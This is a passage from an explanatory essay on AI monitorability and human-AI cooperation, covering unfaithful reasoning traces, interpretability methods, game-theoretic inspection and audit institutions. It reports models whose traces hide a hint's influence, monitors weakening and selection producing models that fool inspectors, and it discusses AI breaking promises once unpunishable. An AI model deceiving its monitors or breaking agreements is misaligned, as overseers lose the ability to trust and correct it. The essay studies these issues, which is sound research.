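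In a smaller group of tests, length did not explain the gap. One set of health questions included the patient's own opinion, which shifted Astra's answers. The reasons in its traces nevertheless looked independent of that opinion, much as in the original hint experiments. Astra's traces were less informative about this kind of influence than its predecessor's, but Astra acknowledged the patient's opinion more often in its final answers, so users could learn more from those.

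Across all the tests, monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with its predecessor. Monitors that saw everything, including the reasoning traces, generally did worse with Astra. The traces still provided much more information than actions alone.

AISI examined the same model before its release and found that it reasons in a compressed style. People could generally follow the raw traces, but the traces contained more unclear phrases than those of earlier models. A reader who knew the context would probably understand some of these phrases.

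AISI also measured how much mathematics Astra can do without a reasoning trace. It rated competition problems by how long a good student would need to solve them, then found the difficulty at which a model answering immediately solves half. This was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that by December AISI's estimate was about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for earlier models.

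These figures weaken the argument that traces remain informative on hard tasks. That argument applies to tasks that are hard for the particular model, and many problems that used to require written steps no longer do. News reports have suggested that Astra sends information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, which would allow longer calculations without any text. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not confirmed this.

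Other developers describe a similar but milder trend. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised concerns like OpenAI's, especially about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. Its audits regularly find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind calls the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", but describes its reasoning traces as legible and informative and found no spontaneous attempts to obscure them. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, the company's alignment team says traces are legible because models learn from human language in their initial training, but it is preparing for the possibility that traces stop being useful for monitoring.

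In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. OpenAI is investigating alternatives to reading reasoning traces, including methods that monitor the network's internal activity.

### Examining the network

Those methods draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers examine activations, the numbers that the network's units produce as they process a text. They search these for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something a person can name, such as "a number near 36". A circuit is a group of connected features that together perform a task. To test an explanation, researchers suppress a feature, strengthen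 it or swap it for another while the network is running, and check whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is correct.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, used this approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They drew attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on the way to an output. Claude used two paths at the same time. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 produced a rough total of about 92. On the other path, features that work like a table of memorised sums combined the last digits, 6 and 9, to give a last digit of 5. Together, these results give the correct answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

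When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because Claude had not used that method. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to describe addition from text that people wrote, but learned to do addition separately, by getting better at predicting the results of sums.

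The same description might have been faithful if Claude had written it before answering, because the carried 1 would then have been part of the text and Claude could have used it to calculate the tens.

Examining a network can also show that a trace is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation that arrived at 4, inventing some of the arithmetic. Its internal activity showed that these steps had little effect on the answer, which came from the hint. A reader who knew the subject might have spotted the false arithmetic, but could not have learned from the trace that the hint was responsible.

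### How far explanations of the network reach

Attribution graphs let people check a model's reasoning without relying on the model's own account, but in 2025 they covered only a small part of what models do. Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a fraction of the mechanism. One reason is that the researchers had to analyse a substitute for the original network, built from features people could interpret, which reproduced the original's calculations imperfectly.

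The addition problem is also tiny, whereas some of the traces that Du and colleagues studied had hundreds of steps. A reader can get through such a trace in minutes, but a researcher explaining the response from the model's internals would have to follow the calculations behind every token.

An explanation of a network can be plausible but wrong, just as a model's own written explanation can. Researchers usually name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The name may be too narrow if the feature also activates weakly in other contexts, so they have to test it on new texts. They also have to show that the feature affects the model's output and isn't just correlated with it.

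Interventions provide the strongest evidence of this. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Their graph suggested that the model first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital. If so, replacing the Texas features with those for California should change the answer to Sacramento. It did, and there would have been no reason to expect that if the graph were merely plausible.

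An intervention that leaves the output unchanged is harder to interpret, because networks can contain backups, like the two grounds for refusal in the bank's "A or B" rule. The output may stay the same even when a feature that had been contributing to it is removed. A very strong intervention can also push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, where its behaviour is weak evidence of how it usually works. Findings may also not generalise, since a circuit that explains the model's output on one prompt may not explain its output on another.

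Barez and colleagues want researchers to use such interventions to check written reasoning as well. One technique they recommend is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In a hint experiment, researchers could run the same question with and without the hint, then copy activations from the run without it into the run with it. If the model returns to the answer it gave without the hint, the hint was acting through the activations they replaced. They could then compare this result with the trace, without relying on the model to mention the hint.

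## The argument that cooperation requires inspectable reasoning

Researchers can explain only a small part of what happens inside a language model, so it matters whether people need such explanations before they cooperate with one. The question matters most for agreements that the other party could gain by breaking. The argument that agreements require inspectable reasoning, which others can check without taking the reasoner's word for it, has four premises:

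1. Where breaking an agreement pays, cooperating is rational only with good enough evidence that the partner will keep it.
2. Reliable and unreliable partners can give equally plausible accounts of themselves.
3. Inspection can tell them apart.
4. Nothing else does so well enough.

If all four are true, people should enter such agreements only with partners whose reasoning they can inspect.

### How much evidence an agreement needs

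Suppose that cooperating gains a person 2 units if the partner keeps the agreement and loses 6 if the partner breaks it, while refusing to cooperate gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the probability that the partner keeps the agreement, cooperating is worthwhile when

2*p* − 6(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 0.75

Suppose also that 70% of such partners keep their agreements. On average, cooperating then loses 0.4 units, so the person should refuse unless further evidence raises the probability. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

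*p* = 0.70*K* / (0.70*K* + 0.30*B*)

where *K* is the share of keepers who would produce the evidence and *B* is the share of breakers who would.

| Evidence | Keepers who produce it | Breakers who produce it | Probability of keeping | Average result of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| A plausible account | 95% | 90% | 0.71 | −0.31 |
| Passing a good inspection | 95% | 20% | 0.92 | +1.34 |
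| Passing a poor inspection | 95% | 80% | 0.73 | −0.12 |

Almost all keepers and almost all breakers can give a plausible account, so hearing one barely changes the probability. Cooperation is worthwhile here only if the ratio *K*/*B* exceeds about 1.29. The ratio is 1.06 for the plausible account, 4.75 for the good inspection and 1.19 for the poor one. An inspection that 95% of keepers pass is enough only if fewer than about 74% of breakers pass it too.

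The required probability also rises with the possible loss. If a broken agreement lost the person 60 units instead of 6, they would need a probability of almost 0.97 that the partner would keep it, and passing even the good inspection would not raise the probability that high. With a loss of 6 units, passing the good inspection would still not raise the probability to 0.75 if fewer than about 39% of partners kept their agreements.

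### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied what happens when inspection is perfect. They usually start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, use these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
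|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| I defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so two self-interested players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Each player needs the other's choice to depend on their own, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still earns the most by defecting.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way to create this dependence. Each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the simplest successful program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of it earn 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither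 player can gain by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

The solution is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect against it, even though the two programs would still behave the same way.

A more robust program tries to prove what its opponent will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes one called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches every possible proof up to a certain length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no opponent can exploit it.

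Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough. They may seem bound to get stuck, because each needs a proof about the other, which is looking for a proof about the first. When Critch and colleagues put the case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% predicted that both programs would run out of proofs and defect.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies the theorem to FairBot, a similar program from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

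1. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If a proof of *P* exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true.
3. The formal system can prove step 2, because it follows from the programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove *P*.
5. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

DUPOC needs a version of the theorem that allows for limited proof lengths. Because the programs reason about behaviour instead of comparing text, they could be written in different programming languages.

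Critch and colleagues also describe a program that sounds friendlier because it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Yet two copies of this program defect against each other, because a proof that both defect is self-fulfilling in the same way. A true and appealing summary of a program's policy can therefore mislead even experts about what the program will do.

DUPOC cooperates only if it can verify that its opponent will cooperate. If an opponent would cooperate but its code is too complex to analyse within the length limit, DUPOC defects. Where programs like DUPOC are common, other programs benefit from being easy to read as well as cooperative.

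### When openness is dangerous

Inspection can also reveal weaknesses that others could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries close to war over territory. One is stronger than its rival thinks and could avoid a war by letting inspectors see its army, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the rival could attack. It may therefore refuse inspection, which leads to a war that both countries would have preferred to avoid.

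Their solution is conditional disclosure. Each side submits a program that reveals its private information only if the other side's program commits to the agreed terms. It punishes any other program and reveals nothing to it. They prove that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that leaves each player at least as well off, on average, as the others' harshest punishment would. They also say that current systems lack these abilities.

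*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda, uses the game of Chicken to illustrate another danger. Two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by throwing away the steering wheel, but only if the other driver can see it. Transparency can therefore encourage threats as well as promises.

### What people and neural networks lack

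These results require each side to hand over the code that determines its choices. People have no such code, and researchers can so far read only fragments of what a neural network's weights do. The inspected system must also be the one that acts later, but a developer can retrain a model after the inspection, just as a person can change their mind. Finally, each side has to read the other, and even perfect access to an AI system would not let the system read the people it was dealing with.

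Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest getting around a language model's unreadable weights by having the model write a short program that acts on its behalf. Others can then inspect and test the program, and sometimes prove facts about it, without understanding the model.

The researchers tested whether language models could read such programs, using 239 strategies from a public library. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. The test used ordinary strategies, and a program written to disguise a betrayal might be harder to read. A readable program also governs only the decisions its owner hands over to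 it, so a model could keep an agreement through the program and cheat in some other way.

Reading an opponent's code has worked poorly in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored it and played at random. Glass therefore replaced code with strategies written in plain English. In this game, one player has a sum of money and can either split it equally with the other player or keep it all. A language model makes the choice by applying the first player's strategy to the text of the second player's strategy.

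The winning strategy of the nine was to share with a player if and only if that player would share in return. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. When players can read each other's strategies, conditional cooperation does well and selfishness does badly. However, players in this game have to follow their written strategies, whereas a language model's description of its own intentions doesn't guarantee how it will act.

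### When predictability is enough

The premise that cooperation needs evidence of reliability is limited to agreements that someone could profit by breaking. In the Stag Hunt, another game that Clifton describes, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. Nobody gains by betraying a cooperator, so each player only has to think the other more likely than not to cooperate:

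3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.5

A promise to cooperate can help, because a player who expects to be believed does best by keeping it. The promise isn't proof, since a player who planned to defect out of caution would also gain from being believed (a payoff of 2 instead of 1). Many tasks that people share with machines also offer no gain from betrayal. A driver who doesn't know why a navigation system always chooses motorways can still work well with it.

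Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026), in *Rationalize*, propose that people and AI systems analysing data together should both state their purposes, assumptions, evidence and inferences, because neither can see the other's thought processes. This could help two honest partners find where they disagree. But it relies on each side's own account, so it does not protect against a partner who gains by misstating its reasoning.

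In many other cases the partners' goals partly conflict, as when a person negotiates a job offer with an AI recruiter. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) reports that transparency in such cases can improve communication and make the AI seem more open, but can also lower users' trust and sense of success, because it reveals that the AI's goals compete with theirs. Lower trust may be appropriate if the goals do compete.

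Predictable cooperation can even be a disadvantage when partners can gain from betrayal. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged messages before choosing. Some participants played with other people and the rest with AI agents that had a cooperative, selfish or fair persona, and everyone knew whether their partners were human.

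The cooperative agents kept all their promises, yet people cooperated with them significantly less than with other people. Participants were divided over whether others would return the agents' generosity or exploit it. The fair agents, which balanced their own interest against the joint interest and occasionally broke promises, received about as much cooperation as human partners. The personas also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that breaking promises helps. But in a single round of this game, evidence that a partner will cooperate gives a selfish person a reason to defect.

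### What a partner's own account is worth

Wang and colleagues' experiment also supports the premise that unreliable partners can sound reliable. Selfish agents reached agreements to cooperate with people almost as often as cooperative agents did, but often broke them. Participants rated the selfish agents' messages about as highly as those of human partners. They still cooperated least with the selfish agents, probably because they had seen how such agents behaved in earlier rounds.

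Self-explanations do carry some information. Mayne and colleagues found that language models' explanations help observers predict what the models will do in similar cases. In the worked example, a small improvement would change the decision. If 70% of breakers could give a plausible account, rather than 90%, hearing one would raise the probability that the speaker will keep the agreement to 0.76, just enough to justify cooperating.

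That evidence comes from models with no evident reason to mislead anyone. A partner who plans to break an agreement can learn which explanations convince people and give one of those. The premise is therefore most plausible for capable partners with a lot to gain from deception, and much less plausible for systems that have no motive to deceive or are bad at it.

### Partners selected to pass the inspection

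The share of breakers who pass an inspection may also rise over time. Developers who discard or retrain every model that fails will end up with models that pass, and some of these may have learned to satisfy the inspectors without becoming more reliable. If this raised the share from 20% to 80%, people in the worked example should stop cooperating even with partners who had passed.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models this kind of selection in an economy where firms use machines to produce consumer goods and more machines. Each new machine inherits the software of the one that made it. Small errors can create software that devotes slightly too much to copying itself. If buyers can see exactly what the software does, they pay less for such machines, which then die out.

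The outcome is very different if buyers see only an imperfect signal. A fault gives a machine an advantage in copying itself, and as the fault gets smaller, the expected penalty from buyers shrinks much faster than the advantage. For example, suppose a fault of size *e* brings an advantage of *e* and an expected penalty of 10*e*². A fault of 0.5 then brings an advantage of 0.5 and a penalty of 2.5, so it disappears. A fault of 0.01 brings an advantage of 0.01 and a penalty of only 0.001, so it spreads, and further small faults can build on it. Ely and Szentes prove that unless transparency is perfect, the only stable outcome is for machines to produce nothing but machines.

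This result depends on strong assumptions, including that machines copy their own software and that market prices are the only check on them. The signal in the model also comes from a machine's output, so it resembles monitoring more than inspection. Inspection is better suited to a single agreement with a lot at stake, because a large betrayal should be easier to detect than a tiny fault. But the model shows how a small, constant rate of error that is harmless in one generation can be disastrous over many.

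Inspection can also encourage honesty. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an article on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a dealer who offers a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer should be at least 80% sure that it works before paying. A shrewd dealer brings out working cars for mechanics, who can tell the difference, and broken ones for everyone else.

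The possibility of inspection thus changes which car the dealer offers. The worked example leaves this out by assuming a fixed share of breakers. Inspection can make AI systems more reliable or merely better at passing inspection, depending on which is easier for them. A dealer may find it cheaper to supply a working car than to fool a mechanic, but fooling an inspector who understands little about cars could be cheaper than either.

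### How people cooperate without inspecting each other

One objection to the premise that nothing else works well enough is that people keep agreements all the time without being able to inspect each other's brains. They can't rely on each other's stated reasons either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who, when choosing between four identical pairs of stockings, tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None gave its position as a reason. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false explanation.

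Nick Chater and Simon Myers, in an article for Warwick Business School, argue that people cope with confabulation by testing what others say. People ask how someone would act if the facts were different, challenge contradictions and check whether the person stays consistent over time. Chater and Myers recommend testing AI systems in the same way, during routine use as well as before release. They concede that a system could pass all these checks and still be deceiving its users, and that people understand each other partly because they have similar minds. This kind of questioning is therefore better at exposing confusion than skilled deception.

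Repeated dealings are a stronger substitute for inspection, because a partner who breaks an agreement loses the benefits of future ones. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators earned 30 points each and two defectors earned 17 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so games lasted five rounds on average.

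Suppose the partner might be a conditional cooperator, who cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, or a permanent defector. A player can start by cooperating and switch to defecting if betrayed, or can defect from the beginning. The expected totals are:

| | Partner is a conditional cooperator | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Start by cooperating | 5 × 30 = 150 | 0 + 4 × 17 = 68 |
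| Always defect | 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 | 5 × 17 = 85 |

Starting with cooperation gains 45 points against a conditional cooperator and loses 17 against a permanent defector, so it is worthwhile if the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is above 17/62, or about 27%. In a single round, cooperating would not be worthwhile at any probability. Repetition therefore greatly reduces the evidence a player needs before cooperating.

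The 234 participants in the experiment played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or another person. They cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds when they couldn't communicate, and in 84% when they could chat with it once before each game. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish defection.

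Anwar and Georgalos think a single chat was enough because the AI was predictable. It usually began by cooperating, followed the rule it had announced and rarely defected first. They didn't compare it with a less predictable AI, so this explanation is untested. But the result shows that people can cooperate with an AI at a high rate without access to its reasoning.

The experiment also hints that people may stop guarding against betrayal when their partner is an AI, which would make them easy for a less cooperative AI to exploit. When participants could chat before every round, the most common strategy against people was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, with an estimated share of 40%. Against the AI, the estimated share of tit-for-tat was zero, and the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation. However, most games contained little defection, so the researchers couldn't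 clearly separate participants who would never have retaliated from those who had no occasion to.

Repeated interaction may also restrain AI systems less than it restrains people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared games with fixed partners to games with changing partners. People cooperated considerably more with fixed partners, but most of the open-source language models either cooperated a lot with both or cooperated more with changing partners. Their cooperation apparently didn't depend on the prospect of meeting the same partner again, so if they had a reason to defect, the threat of losing future cooperation might not deter them.

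*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists other methods, such as making promises binding or linking one agreement to others, as countries do in trade negotiations. A contract changes the payoffs. If the partner in the worked example had to pay the person 5 units for breaking the agreement, the person's loss would fall from 6 units to 1. Cooperating would then be worthwhile at any probability above one third, and 70% of partners keep agreements anyway. But somebody has to detect the breach and make the partner pay, so people who can't inspect the partner themselves need institutions that can act for them.

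A good track record can also support trust, as reliabilists argue, but only if the next case resembles the earlier ones. A partner who has kept a hundred small agreements may still break the first one they would gain from breaking.

### Whether AI systems would keep a bargain

All these substitutes fail against a partner who has nothing left to fear or gain from the other side. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who knows which round is last can defect in that round without risking retaliation. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to European powers breaking treaties with Native Americans once those nations could no longer resist.

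The article considers a bargain in which people let an AI they could still shut down develop into a superintelligence. In return, the AI promises to devote a significant fraction of the universe's resources to a future that people would consider wonderful. The article predicts that the AI would break this promise, for two reasons. Human honour is a product of our particular evolution, so training is unlikely to reproduce it in an AI. A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish it.

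Even an AI that could bind itself would have trouble making this bargain, because people couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. If the AI offered them tools for checking, they would have to know whether the tools worked. They would also need to predict the decisions of the superintelligence the AI might become, which is harder than learning what the present AI intends. According to the article, two superintelligences might read each other well enough to make such deals, but people could not take part.

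The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are more optimistic about agreements with AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. They propose giving such systems the right to own property and make contracts. An AI could then gain more from continued trade than from a single attack, even if it cared nothing for people or promises. This argument relies on the logic of repeated games, so trade restrains the AI only while people can offer something that it can't more profitably take or make for itself.

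The two views are partly about different systems. Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that people could still fight, while the article's main prediction is about one far more powerful than we are. The article accepts that weaker AIs may keep their deals. GPT-5.2's behaviour in a laboratory game is evidence about those weaker systems, but not about a superintelligence with no reason to fear retaliation. The claim that an AI would lack honour is inferred from how evolution and training differ, and no experiment has tested it on a superintelligence.

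The argument for inspectable reasoning is strongest in this kind of case, where a betrayal would do great harm and the victims could not respond. But the high stakes also make the required standard of inspection very hard to meet. If a broken agreement did 1,000 times as much harm as a kept one did good, a person would need to be more than 99.9% sure that the system would keep it. A partial view of the system's reasoning would provide far less certainty than that.

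### People are opaque to AI systems too

An AI system considering an agreement with people would face the same problem, because it can't inspect their brains and the reasons they give may be confabulated. Their record would not reassure it either, since participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment broke promises to all three kinds of AI agent more often than to other people. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that in 2024 some users promised ChatGPT $2,000 for a more thorough answer without intending to pay. The article condemns this, arguing that fair dealing should not depend on whether the other party is conscious.

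Making AI systems inspectable would therefore solve only half the problem. People could find out whether an AI meant to keep an agreement, but an AI that cooperated only on good evidence would still lack evidence about their intentions. The developer could offer a contract or a public record of promises kept, the same substitutes that people use with each other.

### When people learn that their partner is a bot

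Telling people that they are dealing with a machine is a simple form of outward transparency. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on how this affects cooperation. In it, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, some with another person and some with a bot that learned as it played. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about whether their partner was human and misled the rest, so that they could separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of the label.

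Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with people. The bots did better mainly because cooperation between people declined over time. But participants cooperated less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. Disclosure lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made essentially no difference.

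The experiment shows that true information can mislead. Participants responded to the bot label as if it signalled an unreliable partner, although the bots were better than people at sustaining cooperation. Because the experiment concerns a bot's identity and not its reasoning, it doesn't show that inspecting the reasoning would reduce cooperation.

Later studies have found the same penalty in some settings and not in others. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people more often made decisions that lowered payoffs with AI partners in all five games it tested. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, while the Japanese participants treated both alike.

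In other experiments, the partner's behaviour mattered more than the label. People cooperated as much with Wang and colleagues' fair agents as with other people. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people who could chat before every round cooperated at least as much with the AI as with a human partner. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people contributed to a common fund in groups of four that always included one bot. Labelling the bot as AI or human made no detectable difference to contributions, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than five tokens out of 100. But participants saw only the group's total contribution, so they could not single out the bot.

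One possible reason for the penalty is that people think nobody suffers when they exploit a machine. In an experiment with 1,198 people, reported in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023), participants reciprocated substantially more when they knew a human would receive the machine's earnings.

This doesn't seem to protect people in every setting. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. All the players were human, but the researchers labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round, mostly because they got worse terms in the agreements they joined. The gap was £0.160 per round when the instructions described the AI as independent and £0.148 when they described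 it as acting for a human, a difference that could be due to chance. People who send an AI system to bargain for them may therefore get a worse deal because of the label, even if the system bargains as well as they would.

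## Inspection on behalf of people who cannot inspect

Even if researchers learn to inspect AI reasoning reliably, most people who depend on an AI system will never do so themselves. They lack the training and the time, and developers often keep the weights and raw reasoning traces private. Experience of using the system is a weak substitute for inspecting it. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every 1,000 answers, someone who asks 100 questions has about a 90% chance of never receiving any, and might not recognise it if they did. Their trust therefore has to rest largely on outward transparency, meaning what others disclose about the system.

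### Why disclosure does not prevent deception

The philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned the value of such disclosure in BBC lectures about British hospitals, schools and other institutions. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) argues that people should aim to place trust well, rather than to trust more. Deception prevents this, and transparency removes secrecy but not necessarily deception, because a published statement can still be false. Openness may even encourage evasion, since head teachers who expect their references to become public may write bland ones that are useless to an employer.

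O'Neill argues that people can place trust well when they can trace a claim to a particular source and run some check on it. More information does not help if they cannot assess it, and agreement among several sources does not help either, because the sources may have copied from one another. The people judging used-car prices made a similar mistake when they took two assessments from the same language model as confirmation.

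A developer's system card could be public, accurate and detailed and still give most users no good basis for a decision, because they can't repeat the tests or tell which ones the developer left out.

O'Neill also points out that polls reported growing mistrust while British institutions were becoming more open. This is weaker evidence than her argument about deception. She herself says such polls are a poor guide to whom people trust, since people who claim to distrust surgeons still want their operations. Even if trust fell, something other than openness may have been the cause.

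### Judging the experts

One reply to O'Neill is that disclosure doesn't have to work through ordinary readers. Few savers read a bank's accounts, but all savers benefit if auditors do. O'Neill largely agrees, and wants institutions to report to people who have enough time and experience to assess the evidence and can then give an independent judgement. In a later talk, *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit*, she compares this with buying a computer, where shoppers who know nothing about electronics can still consider the brand and the guarantee.

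However, users then have to decide whether to trust the experts. O'Neill thinks there is no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians. Untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, and an expert's report may be as hard to assess as the thing it describes. Simplifying the report can make it misleading. For example, school league tables based on average exam passes are easy to read, but they count a pass in an easy subject the same as a pass in a hard one.

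Still, an inspector can be easier to judge than a neural network. People can find out who pays the inspector, what the inspector saw, whether earlier reports were right, and whether any of them contained bad news. Approval is weak evidence that a system is safe if the inspector passes unsafe systems almost as often as safe ones.

### The three-party account of cooperation

In *Cooperation After the Algorithm*, Codreanu (2026) argues that stable cooperation between people and AI requires a third party, an institution that sets rules, monitors what happens and distributes losses. Her main example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case in which a court sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Using ChatGPT had felt like working with a colleague, but the lawyers bore all the consequences.

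Codreanu's model says that relying on an AI system is justified when

VOI(*ω*, *g*, *π*) − *C*(*u*, *d*) − *L*(*a*, *ω*; Λ) > 0

VOI, the value of information, is what the user can expect to gain from consulting the system. It depends on the task *ω*, the quality of governance *g* and the system's policy *π*, such as when it admits uncertainty. *C* is the time and effort user *u* needs to consult the system in field *d*. *L* is the expected loss that people still bear after the AI produces output *a*. Λ is the set of rules that determine who pays for errors.

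An institution can improve governance, for example through audit trails and quick correction of errors, which raises the value of the information and lowers the expected loss. It can also introduce liability rules that move some of the loss from the user to the system's supplier.

These two changes have different effects. Suppose each use of an AI research tool is worth $200 to a lawyer, takes $50 worth of effort and has a 2% chance of causing a $10,000 loss.

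| | Lawyer's expected loss | Supplier's expected loss | Net value to the lawyer | Net value to both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer bears every loss | $200 | $0 | −$50 | −$50 |
| They share losses equally | $100 | $100 | +$50 | −$50 |
| They share losses and monitoring halves the errors | $50 | $50 | +$100 | +$50, minus the cost of monitoring |

Sharing the losses makes the tool worthwhile for the lawyer, but the errors do as much damage as before. The arrangement helps overall only if it reduces errors, perhaps because the supplier now has a reason to prevent them. Codreanu expects monitoring and shared liability to work together, but the inequality does not show how strongly suppliers would respond.

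Codreanu's argument also doesn't establish that cooperation is impossible without institutions. Codreanu defines a threshold, *g*\*, as the minimum quality of governance at which the inequality can hold, so cooperation needs at least that much by definition. How much governance a task needs is an empirical question, and Codreanu gives no estimates. Someone who asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe has so little to lose that relying on the answer is worthwhile with almost no governance.

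In the model, the AI is a source of errors rather than a party that decides whether to keep an agreement. Codreanu calls ChatGPT's invented citation a defection, but ChatGPT gained nothing from it. The model's parties with a motive to defect are organisations that deploy AI without audit trails or clear responsibility and leave users to bear the risk. This is a useful addition to the argument about inspectable reasoning, because even a perfectly honest AI could leave its users worse off if the company behind it made them bear the consequences of every mistake.

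Codreanu acknowledges that the framework needs testing, that it assumes rational, capable institutions, and that it does not fully address developers' power over the people their systems affect. Monitoring may also cost more than small organisations can afford. The proposed remedies include a written charter of who owes what to whom and an audit before deployment, with a named person who can halt the system. A company could adopt all of these and still give its auditor too little access to find problems.

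### What outside evaluators can see and publish

For the most advanced AI models, the inspectors are mainly small outside organisations that work by agreement with the developers. One of them, the nonprofit METR, tests these models and assesses their risks. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces. The companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

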